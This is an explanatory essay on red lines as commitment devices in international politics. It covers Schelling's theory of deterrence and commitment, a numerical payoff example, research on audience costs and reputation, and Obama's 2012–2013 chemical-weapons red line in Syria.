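# Red lines as commitment devices, from deterrence theory to AI

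## What a red line is and how commitment makes it work

A red line is a threshold that one party declares to another, with a stated or implied response if the other crosses it. Governments draw most of the well-known ones, often around weapons. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, says the phrase is fairly new in foreign policy but the practice is as old as threats. Its examples include three American ultimatums to Taiwan over nuclear work in the late 1970s, and the line that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew on a chart at the United Nations to mark a limit on Iran's uranium enrichment. Since 2024, campaigners have proposed red lines for artificial intelligence as well.

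With all of these declarations, carrying out the response usually hurts the party that threatened it, so the other side has reason to doubt that it will happen. Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, gave the standard account of how to deal with this problem in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. He was writing about the Cold War, but in Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), Gavin puts him at the top of the list of what people read first about nuclear strategy.

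### The parts of a red line

The *declarer* draws the line, and the *target* is the party whose conduct the declarer wants to restrain. The *threshold* is whatever counts as a crossing. The *response* is what the declarer says it will do about a crossing, or leaves the target to infer. The *assurance*, which people tend to forget, is the promise implicit in any threat that the declarer will not punish a target who complies. Robinson and colleagues include the first four parts in their definition; the assurance comes from Schelling.

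A plain prohibition sets a threshold but doesn't commit anyone to respond when it is crossed. International law forbids the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances, but the ban does not oblige any particular state to respond to a violation, and Robinson and colleagues argue that other legal rules forbid most of the military responses a state might threaten. When President Obama threatened to retaliate if Syria's government used such weapons, he added a declarer and a response to an existing threshold.

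A bluff differs from a red line only in that the declarer is unwilling to respond, which the target cannot see. The target also cannot tell a bluff from a sincere threat that the declarer will later abandon, and Schelling notes that nations have a record of both.

A private resolution may reflect real willingness to act, but the target doesn't know about it. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday machine that retaliates automatically but fail to tell the Americans. Something a little like this happened in Korea. In May 1950, Schelling writes, nobody could have guessed with confidence that the United States would fight a major war for the South. Whoever decided on the invasion apparently guessed wrong, and the willingness to fight that the United States later showed did not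 deter them.

### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Red lines come in two kinds, and President Kennedy used both in his television address of 22 October 1962, which made the Cuban missile crisis public. The first is deterrence, which means persuading someone not to act by threatening a response if they do. Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. The Soviets could comply by doing nothing, and Kennedy could wait indefinitely.

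Compellence means using a threat to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. Schelling proposed the word because English had no good opposite for "deterrence". In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets had already put missiles in Cuba despite American warnings, so Kennedy demanded that they dismantle and remove them, and he kept a naval blockade around the island until they did.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off compliance. The demand is also harder to specify, since "stay where you are" is clear but "go back" leaves open how far. And a target that gives in does so in public. The Soviets could say that they had never meant to invade Western Europe, but they could hardly say that they had already been planning to remove their missiles from Cuba.

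That last difference makes successful deterrence harder to recognise than successful compellence. As Robinson and colleagues point out, a target that was deterred looks exactly like one that never wanted to cross. Schelling concedes that no one can be sure NATO kept the Soviets out of Western Europe. His success stories are best read as illustrations of a mechanism, because they cannot show how often it works.

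Deterrent and compellent threats both need an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't." A target that expects to be shot either way may as well take the step, and if it expects an attack soon, it has a reason to move faster. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025) criticizes foreign-policy hawks for neglecting this assurance and focusing only on power and resolve. Deterrence lets the declarer demonstrate the assurance over time, because every day on which nobody shoots confirms it. Compellence offers no such record, so someone told to retreat a mile has to trust that a demand for a second mile will not follow.

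### Schelling's argument

Nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The army and missiles are the same in both cases, and the difference is how much others think the United States would want to use them. As a first approximation, Schelling divides threats at the national border. Others believe a government's threats to defend its homeland even if it never states them, but the government has to convince them of its other threats. Red lines mostly fall in this second group, since few governments announce what everyone already expects.

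A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as much as the target, or more. Schelling's example is a pedestrian who walks out against the lights and makes a truck stop. The pedestrian would be hurt much more in a collision, but the driver does not want one at all, so the threat works if the driver believes the pedestrian will keep walking. Slantchev likewise rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt the opponent more than it hurts the side carrying it out.

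One way for the declarer to make the target believe the threat is to seem a little mad. Schelling cites the chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks past the London police unharmed because he carries explosives in his coat and they believe he would set them off. Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically". Schelling grants that such displays can work. But a government that has to look responsible the rest of the time cannot easily cultivate a reputation for rage, and he would rather it "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity."

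The skill lies largely in removing one's own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who was counting on a retreat has to reconsider. Schelling contrasts this with the Pentagon doctrine of his day, that a president should have as many choices as possible in a crisis. He says more choices are often useful, but some are an embarrassment, because the enemy can see them too and will expect the president to take the easy one. When deterrence fails, he thinks, it is usually because someone saw a way out that the American government had neglected to close.

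Slantchev models the burning bridge as a small game in which two sides each decide whether to escalate a crisis. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5, and if neither does, each gets 0. When neither side can commit beforehand, the equilibrium he finds most plausible has each side escalating with probability one in five, for an average payoff of −0.2. Suppose instead that one side first destroys its own option of restraint, where the other can see it. The other side now gets −5 if it escalates and −1 if it gives way, so it gives way, and the side with fewer choices gets 1. The order of moves matters, because if both sides burn their bridges before either sees the other do it, they both get −5.

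Relinquishing the initiative follows the same logic. The declarer arranges matters so that the target must make the next move, the one that would cause the disaster. Schelling calls this leaving the target the "last clear chance", a term from accident law for the point at which only one party can still prevent the collision. A driver who parks across a road leaves that chance to whoever is coming. The Western garrison in Berlin did much the same. Its 12,000 troops, some 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling says bluntly that they could die, in a way that would have made it impossible for Washington to let the matter rest. The 1962 blockade also worked this way. Once the navy was in position, the Soviets had to choose between turning their ships around and risking a clash.

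Bridges, parked cars and garrisons all take away the declarer's way out, which words alone rarely do. But a declarer can make backing down more damaging by staking its reputation on the response. Schelling interprets the congressional resolution on defending Formosa (now Taiwan) as a way to commit the United States more firmly in the eyes of the Soviets and Chinese. He adds that staking a government's reputation becomes less effective if the government does it for every place it wants others to leave alone. States can also write the commitment into their own orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise against an armed attack whether or not the government said so, and to treat any order to stop as false. Its main purpose was probably discipline and morale, but a would-be invader who read it would have learned that capturing the government might not end the fighting.

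A target can exploit any gap in a commitment. The West was clearly committed to holding West Berlin but only vaguely committed to the integrity of the whole city, so when the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments interpreted their obligations leniently, as Schelling thinks the Soviets had expected. Targets can also exploit a gap in small steps, known as salami tactics. But closing every gap is dangerous too. Slantchev points out that a fully automatic system will eventually respond to a false alarm, which is why American bombers on airborne alert had orders to turn back unless explicitly commanded to attack.

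### A worked example

A hypothetical example with numbers shows how large a commitment has to be. A target decides whether to cross a line, and if it crosses, the declarer decides whether to punish it.

| What happens | Target gets | Declarer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Target holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Target crosses, declarer lets it go | +4 | −4 |
| Target crosses, declarer punishes | −6 | −7 |

Once the target has crossed, the declarer can accept −4 or punish and end up with −7, so it lets the crossing go. The target can predict this, so it compares +4 for crossing with 0 for not crossing, and crosses. Both sides know that punishment would hurt the target badly, but this doesn't deter the target because neither side expects the punishment to happen.

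Real targets are seldom so certain. Suppose the target estimates that the declarer will punish a crossing with probability *p*. This estimate is the line's credibility. Crossing is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, on average. That falls below 0 once *p* is greater than 0.4, so the declarer can deter the target without convincing it that punishment is certain.

The declarer can raise *p* by accepting a penalty for backing down, a loss it takes if it leaves a crossing unanswered, on top of the harm of the crossing itself. With a penalty of 5, the declarer loses 4 + 5 = 9 if it lets the crossing go and 7 if it punishes. It now prefers to punish, and a target that knows this holds back, so nobody loses anything. With a penalty of 2, the declarer loses 6 if it lets the crossing go, which is still less than the 7 it loses by punishing. The target crosses, the declarer backs down, and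 it finishes at −6 instead of the −4 it would have had if it had said nothing. The penalty has to be larger than 3, the gap between punishing and putting up with the crossing, because a smaller one adds to the declarer's loss without deterring the target. Burning the bridge is the extreme case, since it removes the option of letting the crossing go.

A leader might still draw the weaker line as a bluff. If the target wrongly believes it and holds back, the declarer gets 0. Against a target that would otherwise cross, a declarer with a penalty of only 2 does better on average than a silent one as long as targets believe the line more than one time in three. The appeal of this bet may explain some of the weak lines that leaders draw.

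A commitment is worse still if the target has not heard about it. Even when the penalty really is 5, the target crosses, and the declarer punishes and ends up with −7.

A harsher response can deter even when it is less likely, but it can also be harder to make credible. Suppose punishment left the target with −16 instead of −6. A 0.2 chance of it would then deter. But if the declarer also lost 12 instead of 7 by punishing, the penalty for backing down would have to exceed 8 before the declarer would carry out the threat. Schelling makes the same point about tanks facing a riot. The threat they pose is too severe for anyone to believe, so a mildly electrified bumper protects them better.

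The same calculation can include the assurance. Suppose the target thinks there is a chance *r* that the declarer will attack even if it holds back, which would also leave it with −6. Holding back is now worth −6*r*, so the declarer needs *p* to be above 0.4 + 0.6*r*. If the target puts the chance of an unprovoked attack at one half, *p* must be above 0.7. If the target is certain it will be attacked anyway, no threat can deter it.

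So far every target has been open to persuasion, but some are not, perhaps because they value the crossing far more than 4 or don't believe anything the declarer says. Let *q* be the share of targets who cross regardless. A declarer with a penalty of 5 punishes each of them and loses an average of 7*q* per target. A silent declarer lets every target cross and loses 4 each time. Declaring the line is therefore better only if 7*q* is less than 4, which means *q* must be below 4/7, or about 57%. This cut-off assumes that everyone would cross if the declarer kept quiet. If only 70% would, a silent declarer loses 2.8 on average and the cut-off drops to 40%. A declarer rarely knows *q* or the share who would cross without a declared line.

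### The popular version

*Super Thinking* (2019), by Gabriel Weinberg and Lauren McCann, is a handbook of mental models, which are recurring concepts that apply across fields. It is billed as containing more than three hundred of them, in a line quoted in Sloww's *30 Mental Models from Super Thinking by Gabriel Weinberg & Lauren McCann*. The popular highlights on Screvi's *Super Thinking* page include "red line", "nuclear option", "call your bluff" and "zero-tolerance policy". The book's takeaways on conflict, quoted in Davies's *Super Thinking Summary*, are to avoid direct conflict where possible and to consider deterrence and containment if diplomacy fails.

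Those takeaways also include commitment, but as a technique of persuasion and, in an earlier chapter, as a remedy for present bias, the tendency to favour immediate rewards. They retain Schelling's aim of deterring an opponent but don't connect it to his method of giving up one's own options so that the opponent believes the threat.

In the worked example, calling someone's bluff, in the everyday sense, means crossing the line because you put the chance of punishment below 0.4. A nuclear option is the response that costs the declarer 12. A zero-tolerance policy comes closest to Schelling's idea of commitment because it gives up the discretion to overlook small crossings, but it is a commitment only if something prevents the declarer from making exceptions.

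In *Set the Line Before It's Crossed*, the blogger nomagicpill keeps more of the mechanism and applies it to private life, with examples such as friends who don't repay loans, bosses who make illegal requests, and partners who cheat. The setter chooses a general line, defines soft, firm and hard versions of it, decides how many crossings of each to allow, attaches an action to each, and lists the circumstances that would excuse a crossing. The setter then tells the people concerned and prepares to act. nomagicpill worries that someone who waits until the line is crossed will find a reason to let it pass, and that the line will move back a little each time.

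Some of the post's advice applies Schelling's ideas to personal relationships. It suggests arranging to lose $20 if you fail to carry out a punishment that would cost you $10, so that backing down costs more than punishing. It also proposes a script that checks whether a friend has repaid a loan by the deadline and, if not, automatically sends an email ending the friendship. But telling the other person that you will allow a set number of crossings lets them cross that many times without punishment. The list of excuses also leaves a way to back down, which Schelling wanted to remove, although a person who might have misread a friend has better reason to keep one than a garrison does.

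The larger change is that nomagicpill is mostly concerned with the setter's own resolve, whereas Schelling's declarer commits itself in order to influence someone else. For some of nomagicpill's lines, the target hardly matters. Under one of them, the setter will apply for a visa to another country if a government refuses to comply with a court order. That may be a sensible plan, but no government is likely to obey a court for fear of it, so it is a private resolution even if the setter announces it.

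## What makes a red line believed, and what it costs

In the worked example, the declarer's threat became credible only when the penalty for backing down was greater than 3. A government that cannot physically cut off its own retreat needs another source for that penalty. Political scientists have mostly looked at punishment by the leader's own voters and damage to the government's reputation abroad, and they disagree about whether either is large enough to matter.

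### Audience costs

An audience cost is a penalty that a leader's own public or political system imposes for backing down. Most work on the subject starts from James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on.

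Public threats matter in this model partly because the other side can learn something from them about how determined a leader is, since making a threat is riskier for a leader who doesn't intend to fight. A threat can also change what the leader wants to do. As the penalty for backing down grows, a leader who would have given way at the start may come to prefer fighting. An opponent who sees this and can still retreat should do so. If both leaders come to prefer fighting before either has understood the other, they go to war.

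Fearon added, as a working hypothesis, that democracies should be best at this because their voters can remove a leader who backs down. Slantchev (2012) points out in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that the model itself does not depend on the type of government, and later experiments give the hypothesis little support. In *How do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) found that both the American public and a group of elite decision-makers rated democracies as less resolved than autocracies.

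Leaders who expect the public to punish empty threats will avoid making them, so this punishment is hard to observe. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments within opinion surveys. Respondents judged a hypothetical leader who either stayed out of a foreign crisis from the start or threatened force and then backed down. The difference in approval is the audience cost. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger the further the leader had escalated before backing down. Respondents who disapproved tended to say that the leader had been inconsistent or incompetent, or had damaged the country's credibility.

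The penalty for backing down exists, at least in a survey, but it may be too small to make a leader carry out the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not compare it with the political penalty for going to war, as a leader must when a red line is crossed. If fighting would lose more approval than backing down, the leader will back down, and a well-informed target will expect it.

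Part of the disapproval Tomz measured may not make a red line more credible. The leader who bluffs has both threatened force and broken a promise, while the leader who stays out has done neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two effects in an experiment and concluded that earlier studies may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, because some of the disapproval is a "belligerence cost" for making the threat. A leader has already incurred this disapproval by the time the target crosses the line, so it gives no extra reason to follow through.

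The remaining penalty also depends on how the leader explains the retreat. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, it shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. William Nomikos reports similar work with Nicholas Sambanis in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, on the blog Duck of Minerva. They found that people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about how well the leader protected the nation's reputation.

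The historical evidence is weaker still. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 and found no clear case of a public that opposed military action but punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. In the Suez crisis of 1956, chosen for its unusually clear ultimatum, the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish it. The public did punish a leader after the Iran hostage crisis, but a public that already wanted a tougher policy would do that even without a broken threat.

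In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the Nile. The British public was already furious about the French advance when the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Snyder and Borghard conclude that hawkish opinion produced the commitment, rather than the other way round, although publishing the correspondence could easily be mistaken for a leader tying his own hands.

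They also argue that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory needs. In the 1970s, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threats that created a new commitment. Leaders preferred vague threats, which voters can hardly accuse them of failing to carry out. They warned of unspecified "grave consequences", or left themselves room, as the Eisenhower administration did when it promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing."

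Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, he studied great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders avoid statements that would bind them, and that opponents ignore such statements when leaders do make them. Slantchev replies that these claims are inconsistent. If public threats bind a leader, opponents ought to notice, and if they don't, leaders have no reason to avoid them. He adds that some of Trachtenberg's own cases support Fearon. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government faced a severe backlash at home when it accepted a humiliating settlement.

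The contradiction is less serious than Slantchev suggests, because a leader can face a real penalty that the target doesn't see. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people tend to treat an opponent as a single actor and attribute its behaviour to character rather than circumstances. An autocrat who thinks this way may never consider what voters in a democracy would do to their president. The president then has good reason to avoid a binding threat, since it would limit the president's options without deterring the autocrat.

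*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* offers a better reply to the objection that publics care about policy and not consistency. In its model, citizens care only about outcomes, yet their best strategy is still to punish leaders who start crises and then back down. Whether they should punish a leader for backing down instead of going to war, however, depends on the status quo and on how costly the war would be. Audience costs can therefore still discourage leaders from starting crises, but they may not discourage them from backing down after a red line has been crossed, which is when the commitment depends on them.

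Albert Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute, cites Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert as a counterexample to the sceptics. In 2006 Olmert vowed to fight until Hezbollah had released two kidnapped soldiers, disarmed and left southern Lebanon. He failed to deliver, the public overwhelmingly disapproved, and he kept office only by bringing more parties into his coalition. But Olmert did go to war, so Israelis may have been punishing him for how the war went rather than for an empty threat.

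### Reputation

Governments have often acted as if backing down would hurt them more abroad than at home. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to America's reputation. After the battle in Somalia later depicted in the film *Black Hawk Down*, President Clinton warned that if the United States gave in, "It would be open season on Americans." The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* quotes him as an example of the school that thinks reputation matters, and contrasts it with a sceptical school that thinks past behaviour hardly matters.

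Daryl Press and Jonathan Mercer are the best-known sceptics. In their view, a target judges a threat by whether the declarer has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. The target learns little about either from a retreat in a different dispute. If they are right, a government that fights to protect its credibility accepts the losses of fighting without making its later threats more believable, and a red line around a minor interest stays hard to believe however many earlier lines the government enforced.

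In a 2015 statistical study, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that past conduct does matter. In a 2016 article, they found that reputation has a clearer effect on whether a crisis starts than on who wins it, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Before a crisis, a challenger that doesn't want to reveal its plans has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how the other side behaved in earlier disputes. Once the crisis is under way, it can watch the other side's diplomacy and military preparations, which are better evidence. A researcher who looks only at what leaders said to each other during crises would therefore tend to miss the effect of reputation.

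Governments usually hope to draw red lines before anyone has crossed them, and a government's record should help its credibility most at that stage. After a crossing, a good record is a poor substitute for visible preparations to respond.

The survey experiments also support a mixed view. In the study by Kertzer and colleagues, people judging a country's resolve considered its past actions, but also its military capabilities, its stakes and the signals it sent. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) found that countries have large reputations and leaders have moderate ones. A leader's reputation matters more when the leader has more influence over policy. A new president can therefore escape only part of a predecessor's record.

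Even good signals may arrive too late. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) had both groups and individuals estimate an adversary's resolve. The groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information. Leaders generally decide with advisers, so a declarer that first seemed weak may find it hard to correct that impression with a firm statement later.

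### Clear thresholds and salami tactics

A target that believes the threat can still try to get around the threshold. Schelling thought a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parent is shouting at it not to swim out of sight. No single step is worth punishing, and each one makes the next look smaller.

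Schelling's preferred remedy was a threshold with no natural stopping place beyond it. "No gas" is an easier rule to keep in war than "some gas", because once people accept some gas, they can keep arguing about how much to allow and against whom. National borders and rivers work as limits for a similar reason, because everyone can see where they are and expects everyone else to see it too. Where the details of a commitment have to stay ambiguous, Schelling suggested that a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable might help, since a target can't then count on getting away with a small step.

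States often take advantage of unclear lines in territorial disputes. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area. He argues that states are more likely to attempt a seizure in such areas because it is easier to do so without provoking a war.

A government can draw a red line at many points in another state's nuclear programme, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, examine the trade-offs between these thresholds. A proliferator can exploit weaknesses in each while limiting the punishment. For example, a nuclear test is hard to hide, but a state that is forbidden only to test can still build a bomb. Building a weapon is closer to what people fear, but a state might do it in a workshop that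 inspectors never visit. Enrichment comes early enough to leave time for a response, but the state can say it is only making reactor fuel, and the government that drew the line may struggle to justify an attack over that.

Altman later studied declassified records on eleven red lines from the Cuban missile crisis and proposed amending two popular rules. One is that whoever declares a red line loses credibility by failing to punish a crossing, and the other is that a red line must be unambiguous.

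On the first rule, he found that crossings open short "windows of credibility", in which the violator fears retaliation. A target that crossed because it put the chance of punishment at 30 percent still worries about that risk, and may make concessions to remove it. A declarer who moves quickly can offer not to retaliate in return. Kennedy's handling of the missiles fits this pattern, since he held off from bombing and got them removed. But he also had to make concessions, including the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, so the window doesn't fully explain the outcome. A declarer who is still debating what to do when the window closes loses this leverage.

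On the second rule, Altman argues that declarers often do best to make the demand clear and leave the consequences vague. If the demand is vague, the target can move into the grey area, whereas leaving the consequences open lets the declarer choose a response that suits the circumstances. Data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000, collected by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev, show a similar pattern. About 74 percent of sanctions threats were specific about the demand, and those succeeded more often, while only 47 percent were specific about the consequences.

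In Fearon's model, following the advice to keep the response vague weakens the commitment, because a leader who has promised only "consequences" can call almost anything a consequence, and the public has little to punish. The advice therefore suits a declarer whose interest in the matter is already obvious, but one that needs the declaration to make it credible loses much of that credibility by being vague.

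### What the declarer gives up

The largest risk in a binding line is that the declarer will have to carry out a response it no longer wants, because circumstances have changed or because its information was wrong from the start. The Reagan administration once backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after finding out that the Soviets were not sending MiG fighters there. Had the threat been binding, the administration would have had to act on a mistake. Snyder and Borghard argue more generally that each side uses a crisis partly to learn how much the other cares, and that if leaders locked themselves in before learning this, they would fight far more unnecessary wars.

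A public threat can also make the target less willing to comply. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong experimental evidence that people can respond to a challenge by hardening their position, and some indication that they do so for reasons of honour, vengeance and reputation. The target's leader may also have an audience, as Altman and Powers warn in *When Redlines Fail* in the case of Russia and Ukraine. They add that overly aggressive threats can weaken the reason to comply. They argued against sanctioning Russia before it invaded, because sanctions should be as heavy as possible if Vladimir Putin attacked and as light as possible if he didn't. This is a form of Schelling's assurance.

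Despite these drawbacks, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimates that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall. A country with high audience costs starts more disputes, because it expects its opponents to back down, but its opponents start fewer. The estimate comes from a model in which audience costs work as a commitment device, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that they do.

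Governments seem to consider binding commitments too risky. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that the United States and other countries have almost never tied their hands since 1945, because they want to be able to stay out of "the wrong war." He finds that every alliance treaty signed since then is worded loosely enough for a member to sit out a war without clearly violating it. He treats President Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam as an exception. Other presidents, and Johnson himself elsewhere, used the same treaty's flexibility to stay out of conflicts.

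Reiter rejects several of Schelling's best examples. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send troops to Europe as a tripwire, that Khrushchev's attempts to seem mad failed, and that the Soviet "Dead Hand" system never gave a computer the power to start a nuclear war. He also searches two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states for cases that succeeded because of the risk of accidental war. He finds only one partial success, the Cuban missile crisis.

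Evidence about why presidents sent troops can't show how the Soviets viewed those troops. The garrison in Berlin might have deterred an attack even if nobody had put it there for that purpose. Reiter responds that other states often don't believe the deaths of a small force would bring a larger one into the war. That is plausible, but harder to establish than a president's intentions, because the Soviets never tested it by attacking Berlin.

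Reiter thinks states prefer to show resolve by sinking costs rather than tying their hands. They pay in advance for something that shows they care, which doesn't make it any harder to back down later. Fearon argued in 1997 that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands, despite the greater risk of war. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) tested both kinds of signal on members of the Israeli parliament and found that each raised their estimates of a country's resolve. A government that can be believed either way has an obvious reason to sink costs, since that leaves it free to change its mind.

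Reiter argues in part that states avoid some devices that tie their hands because the devices would work and would drag them into a war. He does not claim that tied hands would fail to deter. He limits his argument to commitments to fight, where a mistaken response can be catastrophic. People who write constitutions or criminal sentencing guidelines have less to lose from an inflexible rule, and he expects them to accept one more readily.

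## Obama's chemical-weapons line in Syria

By the summer of 2012, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had been fighting a rebellion for more than a year, and the Obama administration worried that he might be readying his chemical weapons. On 20 August, President Obama told a reporter that a red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that this "would change my calculus" and that there would be "enormous consequences". In *Red Line Revisited*, Singh (2016) says that Obama appears to have drawn the line without consulting his advisers.

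### The wording and the small attacks

Obama was vague about both the threshold and the response. He did not specify how many weapons made "a whole bunch," or whether trucking them from one army depot to another counted as "moving around." He said that crossing the line would change his calculus, which committed him only to reconsider, and "enormous consequences" could mean anything from sanctions to an invasion. Burns and Stravers (2020), in *Obama, Congress, and Audience Costs*, call the remark an unambiguous threat because journalists and officials treated it as one and the administration never corrected them. That describes the politics in Washington reasonably well, but Assad could see for himself that the wording was vague.

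Assad seems to have tested Obama's red line within months. In early December, the press reported that Syria was moving chemical weapons and preparing some of them for the battlefield. The wording of Obama's August warning covered this, but his new warning on 3 December mentioned only use. A White House spokesman explained that "moving around" in the August warning had meant proliferation, such as letting the militant group Hezbollah get the weapons.

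Borghard and Snyder, in *Evading Invasion*, a blog post from that December, treat this as evidence against audience costs. If the theory were right, they argue, the August threat should have stopped Assad. If it didn't, Obama should have acted on it, or voters should have punished him for not doing so. The first two had not happened, and they did not expect the third, because the public did not want to get involved in Syria. Reports at the time suggested that securing the weapons would take 75,000 ground troops. An official told the *New York Times* that "we're kind of boxed in", so the administration felt some pressure to be consistent, but much less than the pressure to stay out.

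The narrower line did not hold for long. In April 2013 the administration said it had evidence that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons at Khan al-Assal, in northern Syria, on 19 March. According to Burns and Stravers, deputy national security adviser Ben Rhodes implied that the deaths so far fell short of the threshold for military action. The United States gave the rebels more help instead. In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2015) count 11 chemical attacks before that August in which the Syrian military acted and Washington failed to respond. A threshold of "a whole bunch" encourages salami tactics, since each small attack can be dismissed as falling below it.

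On 21 August 2013, Syrian forces fired rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, into rebel-held parts of Ghouta, near Damascus. The death toll is disputed. Harvey and Mitton put it at 1,400, including 400 children. Burns and Stravers say more than 1,000, and some early counts were far lower.

### The turn to Congress

Obama could not explain this attack away. On 30 August his secretary of state, John Kerry, said the response mattered "deeply to the credibility and the future interests of the United States". The next day Obama said he would ask Congress to authorise airstrikes, although he maintained that he didn't need its permission. He had bombed Libya in 2011 without asking Congress, and in 2014 he bombed the Islamic State group without waiting for a new authorisation.

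Burns and Stravers think Obama didn't want to strike, expected Congress to refuse, and wanted it to take the blame for backing down. The British prime minister, David Cameron, had just lost a vote on Syria in Parliament, which may have given Obama the idea. Presidents who really want a war authorised tend to put forces in place first, as George H. W. Bush did before the Gulf War, whereas Obama kept reminding his audience of Iraq and Afghanistan. Rhodes recalls him saying that losing the vote would hurt the hawks, because "everyone will see that they have no votes".

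That is good evidence that Obama saw an advantage in losing the vote in Congress, but it doesn't prove that he meant to lose. Rhodes also recalls Obama worrying that if he acted alone, Republicans would turn on him and make any operation impossible to sustain, which gave him a reason to want Congress to approve. On advice from his national security adviser and his lawyers, Obama reserved the right to strike even if Congress refused.

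The evidence that the blame actually shifted is weaker. Burns and Stravers say in a footnote that they make no claim about whether the strategy worked, but in the text they say it "arguably" did. They cite Gallup polls in which Obama's overall approval stayed level between early September and early October, falling 4 points among Republicans and rising 3 among Democrats. Approval of Congress fell from 19 percent in September to 9 percent in November, but a budget fight shut down much of the federal government in October, which is a much more likely reason for that drop. Burns and Stravers also describe Congress as Republican, when Republicans controlled only the House.

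The Monkey Cage's September 2013 blog post *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* argues that Snyder and Borghard use the wrong test for audience costs. A leader can incur an audience cost even if the public is glad he stayed out of a war. The test should be whether the leader would rather never have made the threat. By that test, Obama probably had incurred an audience cost, since he had already drawn criticism for doing nothing about the attacks that spring.

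Both sides can be right. Obama may well have regretted the remark, and the penalty existed, but it was probably too small to commit him. Before 2013, Americans opposed military action in Syria by two to one, so some bad press and the loss of a few points of Republican approval were unlikely to force a strike.

### Why the line did not deter

The line failed as a deterrent, because Assad moved the weapons and then used them, first on a small scale and later on a large one. It might have delayed him, since seven months passed between Obama's remark and the attack on Khan al-Assal, but there is no evidence that he would have used them sooner without it.

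One explanation is that Assad didn't believe the threat. McManus argues in *Threats and Credibility* that Assad could see how hard it would be for Obama to follow through. Obama was only moderately popular, his own party disliked the idea, and both parties in Congress had doubts. In her statistical study of American statements of resolve from 1950 to 2001, a president's visible ability to act predicted success much better than how much he stood to lose by backing down. If she is right, the critics who warned Obama about the consequences of inconsistency had no effect on Assad.

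Bowen, Knopf and Moran (2020), in *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, think that credibility gets too much attention. The usual approach, which they call "resolve plus bombs", is to demonstrate toughness and threaten airstrikes. They find that this was not enough to change Syria's calculations, and argue that the target's motivation and the assurance it receives also matter. Quillen (2026), in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, reviews the book in which they develop the argument. Assad wanted above all to stay in power, and he feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air raid. A threat to his rule might have deterred him, but Obama was unwilling to make one, partly because he feared that Islamic extremists would take over. Obama had also already called for Assad to go, so he could not convincingly promise to leave Assad alone if he complied.

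Quillen likes the book but complains that having three factors makes it too easy to pick whichever one fits the outcome. The factors can also lead to circular reasoning, in which Assad's use of sarin is taken as proof that he felt threatened. That doesn't help predict when he would use it next.

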